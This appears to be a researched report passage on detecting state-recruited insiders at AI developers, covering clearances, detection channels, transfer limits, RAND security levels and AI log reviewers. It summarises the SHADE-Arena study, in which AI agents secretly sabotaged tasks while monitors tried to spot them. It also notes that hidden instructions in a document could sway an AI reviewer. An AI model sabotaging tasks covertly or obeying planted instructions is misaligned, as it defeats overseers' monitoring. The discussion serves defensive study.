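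According to Constantin, Anthropic said in a filing before its stock market listing that people using false identities have applied for jobs and will probably keep doing so, and that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. Strict vetting of applicants helps with the first risk. For the second, the company has to rely on its own monitoring, on staff who report the pressure, or on a warning from outside.

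### Should AI researchers need security clearances?

A security clearance would let the government check an employee against its own intelligence files and keep checking. But a company cannot request one for everyone who handles valuable technology. The employee must need access to classified information, a government body or an existing contractor must sponsor the company, and with rare exceptions only American citizens qualify. An engineer can have access to the weights of an AI model worth billions of dollars and still be ineligible, because the weights belong to the company and are not classified.

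Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI laboratories would need security clearances and constant monitoring of staff to withstand a determined state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, along with government sharing of classified intelligence. Its agenda is based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance and did not rank vetting in the top ten. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, but their disclosure of interests does not list vetting among its services.

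American nuclear power plants offer one model for such vetting. Anyone who enters a plant's sensitive areas without an escort must first pass a background investigation, a psychological assessment and an FBI criminal-record check, and supervisors then watch for changes in behaviour. The plant's operator runs the programme under federal rules, and foreign citizens can pass. Vetting based on this model would not include a search of intelligence files unless the government added one.

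Supporters of closer ties can point to cases in which officials give a company a name but no evidence. A security chief with a security clearance could see some of the evidence and judge its reliability. A formal government requirement would also reduce the legal risk of vetting, because Title VII makes an exception for jobs that a statute or presidential order subjects to national security rules.

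The number of insiders that clearances would stop is harder to estimate. William Bell, Chi Mak and Jonathan Toebbe all held clearances. Their cases don't prove that vetting failed in general, because people without clearances had fewer secrets to sell and nobody can count the recruits whom vetting kept out, but they suggest that a developer should not relax its other controls once its staff have been cleared.

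Secrecy is one of the main objections to sharing classified intelligence with developers. A cleared security chief might know why an engineer lost access to the weights but be unable to tell the engineer, his manager or most of the board. If the information were wrong, as it was about Anming Hu's supposed links to the Chinese military, the people best able to correct it might never see it. Courts offer limited protection, since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally not second-guess the government's decision to refuse a clearance.

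Losing foreign researchers could do more damage than the insiders would. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in America. A degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and many who studied in China have since become Americans, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large part of the workforce. Some of those excluded would legally take their expertise to foreign competitors, who would gain more from a good researcher than from many stolen files.

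The third objection concerns the government's power over the companies. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on, which The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes as never letting "a vendor pull the plug". The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore depend on a temporary waiver for warnings about spies.

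Requiring clearances would add to that power. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election, and suspended those of staff at SentinelOne, the security firm where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so it could keep operating, but an AI developer whose researchers all needed clearances could not if the government suspended them.

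Defenders of cooperation reply that the present arrangements are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models and states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also calls for protection against insiders when the government receives a model, which is sensible because officials with access become targets for recruitment too.

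A narrower arrangement would give security clearances to a few security staff so they could receive warnings, and would not require them for researchers. The Department of Homeland Security has sponsored such clearances for some operators of critical infrastructure. Foreign researchers could keep their jobs, and if the government withdrew the clearances in a dispute, the company would lose the warnings but could continue its research.

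## Which channels could an AI developer realistically rely on by itself?

An AI developer has seven ways to discover an insider without help from counterintelligence. The table ranks them by whether the company can run them alone, whether they can detect an insider before a loss, how many innocent people they affect, and whether they work against an insider coached by a foreign intelligence service. Detection before a loss counts most because a company cannot take back a copied model.

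| Rank | Channel | Can the company run it alone? | Does it act before the loss? | Innocent people affected | Does it work against a coached insider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports of approaches | Yes | Often | Very few | Only if someone else reports the same recruiter |
| 2 | Data alerts | Yes | Sometimes, if the software blocks the transfer | Dozens a year across a large company, about one if limited to model weights | Sometimes for weights, rarely for files he uses every day |
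| 3 | Departure reviews | Yes | Rarely before the copying, often before the files go abroad | Everyone who leaves, briefly | No, because he stays |
| 4 | Colleagues' tips | Yes | Sometimes | Few, but an accusation can do serious harm | Rarely |
| 5 | Physical searches and cameras | Yes, on its own premises | Sometimes | Everyone in the building, lightly | Yes for hidden devices, no for copied files |
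| 6 | Checks on outside ventures | Yes, with public records | Rarely | Few, if it searches for its own name | No |
| 7 | Finding the stolen product | Only if it can examine the product | No | Almost none | No, if a state keeps the product on a closed network |

This ranking of channels is a judgement based on a few dozen cases, and a company with different secrets might rank them differently. For example, a developer worried mainly about eavesdropping on its executives would rank physical searches higher.

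### Reports from staff

An employee can report a recruiter's approach to the company before anyone has copied anything, as happened at Tesla. People who accept an offer keep quiet, but a recruiter who tries several people can be exposed by any one of them who refuses. If he approaches five employees, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

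The company can then search its own email for the same sender or invitation to find out who else received it. It cannot search private accounts, where most recruiters would probably make contact, and a careful intelligence service would choose people who are less likely to report. Even so, this channel costs little and harms almost nobody, so every developer should start with it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), recommends that companies teach staff to recognise an approach and preferably test whether they report suspicious activity.

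Colleagues' tips are less dependable. RAND cites a Pentagon report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. But they may not have reported it, and an arrest can make ordinary behaviour look suspicious in hindsight. A tip is a good reason to check someone's logs, but a company should not count on getting one in time.

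### Alerts, departures and searches

Data alerts work much better for model weights than for ordinary files, because few people need to handle the weights directly. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, 50 to work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. An alert that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people a year would flag about 50 people in a company of 5,000, but only one in a group of 100, whose case investigators could look into properly.

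RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights, as a canary file, on a server that no employee has permission to use. It adds that many experts believe such decoys are ineffective.

Departure reviews caught Hongjin Tan and Xiaolang Zhang quickly. A developer should review the logs of everyone with sensitive access on the day they resign, and go back at least several months, since Linwei Ding's main uploads were more than seven months old when he left Google. Reviewing everyone also avoids singling out people because their destination or nationality worries a manager. But these reviews don't cover recruits who stay in their jobs, and a handler who wants a steady supply of information will tell his recruit to stay.

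Physical searches have an advantage over most other channels because they can find a hidden recorder even if the insider has been coached. RAND recommends thorough searches for unauthorised devices about once a month. OpenAI found a recorder within two days. If someone plants one on a random day, a monthly search has only about a 7% chance (2 ÷ 30) of finding it that quickly, and a weekly search has about a 29% chance. Cameras are more useful for identifying who planted a device than for finding it, and neither searches nor cameras help if an employee photographs his screen at home.

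Searching public announcements for the company's name takes little effort, but it is likely to catch only self-starting insiders like Ding, who need publicity for a business. Finding the stolen product ranks last because by then the loss has already happened. Looking for it is still worthwhile, partly because a stolen model on sale would show that the other channels had failed.

### Three channels and one habit

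Several weak channels can combine into a fairly strong one. In an illustrative example, data alerts have a 30% chance of catching an active insider within a year, colleagues' tips 25%, and checks on outside ventures 15%. If the channels are independent, the chance that all three miss the insider is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.45, so together they have about a 55% chance of catching him.

Now suppose he photographs only documents that his job requires him to open, using his own phone at home. The software records only normal work, and his colleagues don't see him taking photos. Neither channel detects him, so his chance of being caught falls to 15%. If his handler also tells him not to start a company, it falls to almost zero.

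An average can hide this problem. Suppose half of all insiders have the habit, and the 30% and 25% are averages across both halves. Data alerts and colleagues catch none of the careful insiders, so they must catch 60% and 50% of the careless ones, respectively. The three channels together then catch 83% of the careless insiders (1 − 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.85) and 15% of the careful ones, or 49% overall. A company that looked only at the overall figure would think its detection rate was close to the one from the simple calculation, even though it was missing most of the people a foreign service had trained.

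### How long does it take to steal a model?

Even a 55% chance of detecting an insider within a year is of little use if the theft takes an afternoon. Copying one terabyte of model weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. If the yearly chance is spread evenly over time, the company has about a one in 5,000 chance of catching the insider during those hours. A sudden transfer of that size should be easier to notice than slow copying, but an alert that an analyst reads the next morning comes too late to stop the theft.

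The company therefore has to make the theft slower. One of RAND's proposals lets researchers run any code on the weights inside a secure system, but limits how much data can leave it. The total leaving each year might be less than 1% of the size of the weights. RAND also gives the example of a limit of one gigabyte per researcher per month.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. He can store each weight with only four bits of precision, and the model may still work well. Part of a model may also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, which would be 100 gigabytes here. The table shows how likely the company is to catch the insider before he finishes.

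| How the insider copies the weights | Time needed | Chance of catching him first, at 55% a year | Chance of catching him first, at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte with no limit | 2.2 hours | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| 100 gigabytes, using 50 researchers' monthly allowances | 2 months | 13% | 3% |
| 100 gigabytes, using one researcher's monthly allowance | 8 years, 4 months | 99.9% | 74% |
| 100 gigabytes, with a total limit of 1% a year for the whole company | 10 years | More than 99.9% | 80% |

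The allowances also need a combined limit. Fifty researchers with one gigabyte a month each could together remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. One insider would not normally control 50 accounts, but he might if he were helping a state's hackers.

Limiting how fast model weights can be copied out can protect a company even if it never catches the insider. A model that takes eight years to steal will probably be worth very little by the time the insider has all of it. The limit offers no protection if he can switch it off or find another copy of the weights without one, which is why RAND's higher security levels require it to be enforced in hardware.

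RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and expected little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm research without stopping thieves. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. The effect on research depends largely on what researchers need to do. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work require full access to the weights. A company could keep those tools on an isolated network, but that costs more and is harder to expand.

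### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels by the attackers each one should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures relevant to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
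| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Limited ways to use the weights, two-person approval for sensitive code, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Transfer limits built into hardware, logs nobody can edit, at least 24 hours to review changes to code that controls access to the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, and supervised access for everyone |

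A developer worried about recruitment should aim for at least SL4. SL3 covers insiders, but RAND's description of SL3 attackers assumes an insider with good access and few resources, such as a disgruntled employee. A state-recruited insider has the same access and the support of a foreign intelligence service. RAND describes a standard state operation as roughly 100 specialists, including experts in recruiting people, working for a year with up to $10 million.

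RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), but its publication does not show that any company has met it.

Outside estimates put the leading developers well below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay, places them at roughly SL3. That may be too high for some of them. According to *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in May 2025, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops, which even SL2 forbids. The speaker expected this to become less common, and it may have since.

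### What developers have published

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its more capable models. One required two people to approve any access to the weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. Both are useful against insiders, because a lone recruit would need a second person's approval and the limit would slow any attempt to copy the weights out. But Anthropic described the measures as protection against attackers who do not work for a state.

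Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out what these protections had to achieve, included ordinary employees among the threats but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The exclusion covered the people who could steal the weights most easily, because the policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

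Anthropic repeated the exclusion in its February 2026 risk report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that stopping such people would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic deserves credit for saying this publicly. These insiders still face some obstacles, since the two-person rule applies to them too.

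A later incident shows that misuse by people with legitimate access can be hard to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. Nothing in the account suggests that a state had recruited the contractors, and nobody took any model weights. The access had been open for several weeks when an outsider told Anthropic about it in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

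Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose that developers tell regulators how many people can use, modify or copy their internal models, and how many staff they have flagged as possible risks. Developers would also report whether someone who thinks a foreign service is targeting them can report it confidentially. These details would go into a confidential annex, because publishing them could help an insider. That is sensible, but the public would have to trust regulators to notice weak answers. Laws in California and New York already require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, but leave most of the detail to the companies.

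### Can AI models review the logs?

A language model can read the contents of a file, so it could catch some thefts that a simple rule would miss. For example, it might have recognised that Ding's notes described a chip, even without the document details that Google's software relied on. Reading several million events a day this way would be expensive, so a company would probably use ordinary rules to choose which ones the model reads.

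A model could also clear innocent people by checking project plans, calendars and support tickets for an ordinary explanation. Suppose it reviews the year's alerts from the earlier example, which flagged an average of 1.6 recruited employees and 50 innocent ones. If it correctly clears 90% of the innocent people but wrongly clears 10% of the recruited ones, about 1.4 recruited employees and five innocent ones remain for investigators. Recruited employees then make up 22% of the suspects instead of 3%, but the company misses slightly more of them.

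Those error rates are invented, but there are published figures for a related task, spotting sabotage by AI agents. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues gave AI agents ordinary computer tasks together with a secret harmful one, then asked other models to find the sabotage in the records. The best monitor scored 0.87 on a measure called AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. This means it would rate a random record of sabotage as more suspicious than a random innocent one 87% of the time.

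This is a promising result for models that are now old, but it provides little evidence about detecting spies. The researchers knew which records contained sabotage, while a company does not know which employees are insiders. An AUC also does not measure how many innocent people a company would have to investigate to catch most insiders. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers who use AI to monitor other AI systems report what share of known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms. A developer that uses AI to monitor staff should measure the same two things.

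Anthropic already monitors some of its AI use automatically. The contents list of its February 2026 risk report includes monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, after staff use it. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog that examined the company's August report, this kind of monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. The risk reports mainly concern harmful behaviour by AI systems, so this monitoring is weak evidence of how well the company would detect a human spy.

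An AI reviewer also needs access to the company's most sensitive records, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff. An employee could hide instructions in a document to persuade the reviewer that the document was harmless. The reviewer should therefore be able to read logs but not change them, and a person should make every decision that affects an employee.

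### A workable programme

The programme should begin with a contact whom staff trust. Every employee should know the name and phone number of someone in security who handles recruitment approaches, and of someone outside the company, such as a lawyer, in case the suspect works in security. Reporting should be easy and safe, even for an employee who has already accepted a dinner, a trip or a small fee. The contact should also be ready to help employees if a foreign state is threatening their relatives.

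A small team of security, legal and personnel staff should investigate, and no single manager should be able to open, direct or close a case. This would have made it harder for Peter Williams to steer the inquiry at Trenchant. The team should report to a committee of the board and keep a copy of the logs where company administrators cannot edit it. A start-up with too few senior people could hire an outside firm.

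The company should decide in advance when to call the authorities, because people under pressure tend to wait too long or confront the suspect too soon.

| What the company has learned | What it does first | When it calls the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has offered an employee money for data or access | Saves the messages and asks the employee not to reply yet | The same day |
| Someone has copied the weights or tried to | Stops all copying | Immediately |
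| A single data alert has no obvious explanation | Looks for an innocent reason | Only if independent evidence supports the alert |
| An alert involves someone who also hid a foreign trip or job | Saves the logs and limits access quietly | Before anyone questions the employee |
| The suspect is a senior manager | Moves the case to the board committee | As soon as the evidence is credible, and any team member may call |

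Limiting access quietly is easier if nobody has permanent access. RAND recommends that permissions expire regularly, so the company can let a suspect's access lapse without alerting him. RAND also says staff should know how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected access by a senior official.

The same programme could easily become a tool for finding people who criticise the company. If an alert involves documents sent to a regulator, a lawyer outside the employee's chain of management should review it before investigators learn the employee's name. Investigators should have no authority to look for the source of a lawful complaint. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study on protecting research ideas, recommends whistleblower protection and basic security training from the second of its five levels onwards.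 Whistleblower protection also helps detection, because an employee who trusts the company with a safety complaint is more likely to trust it with a report about a recruiter.

People under suspicion need protection too, since most of them will be innocent. The team should normally have independent evidence before it interviews anyone, and give the person a chance to explain. Any restriction should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless the committee renews it. Anyone the team clears should get their access back and a written statement, and their manager should not hold the inquiry against them. The company should not use nationality to choose suspects, and should check whether false alarms fall more heavily on one group.

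Finally, the company should test whether these measures work. RAND recommends giving an outside team employee credentials and, at SL4, having people and software try to smuggle out the weights. A company that caught 14 of 20 attempts would measure a 70% detection rate, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Professional testers may also behave differently from a patient insider. The company would still learn how long it takes to notice a theft, which it needs to know to set its transfer limits.

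### What the programme would still miss

Transfer limits do almost nothing to stop someone from stealing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A researcher can explain such an improvement in a conversation, so there may be no file to track. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered recruitment and other human intelligence methods the most serious threat.

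Their main remedy is to divide research so that few people know all of it. They also suggest canary traps, in which a company spreads deliberate misinformation to trace a leak. For example, it might give each team a slightly different false detail and see which version turns up elsewhere. This could identify the team that leaked, but only if the company sees what the foreign state received. False details could also mislead the company's own researchers.

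The study recommends compulsory holidays and job rotation at its fourth level. These could help detect an insider who never resigns, because a colleague who takes over his work may notice something he has been hiding. They would not reveal someone who does his job normally and reports on it to a handler after work. The study acknowledges that planted operatives remain difficult to detect even at that level.

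The two-person rule fails if a foreign service recruits both people or, more likely, if one of them approves requests without reading them. A senior executive can also give away a lot of information without touching a protected system, for example by leaving his phone with the wrong person.

A long-serving insider like Ping Li could also evade most of the programme if he told no one he had been approached, used only the files his job required, and never resigned or started a company. The public record does not show how Li was eventually detected, so a developer cannot copy the method.
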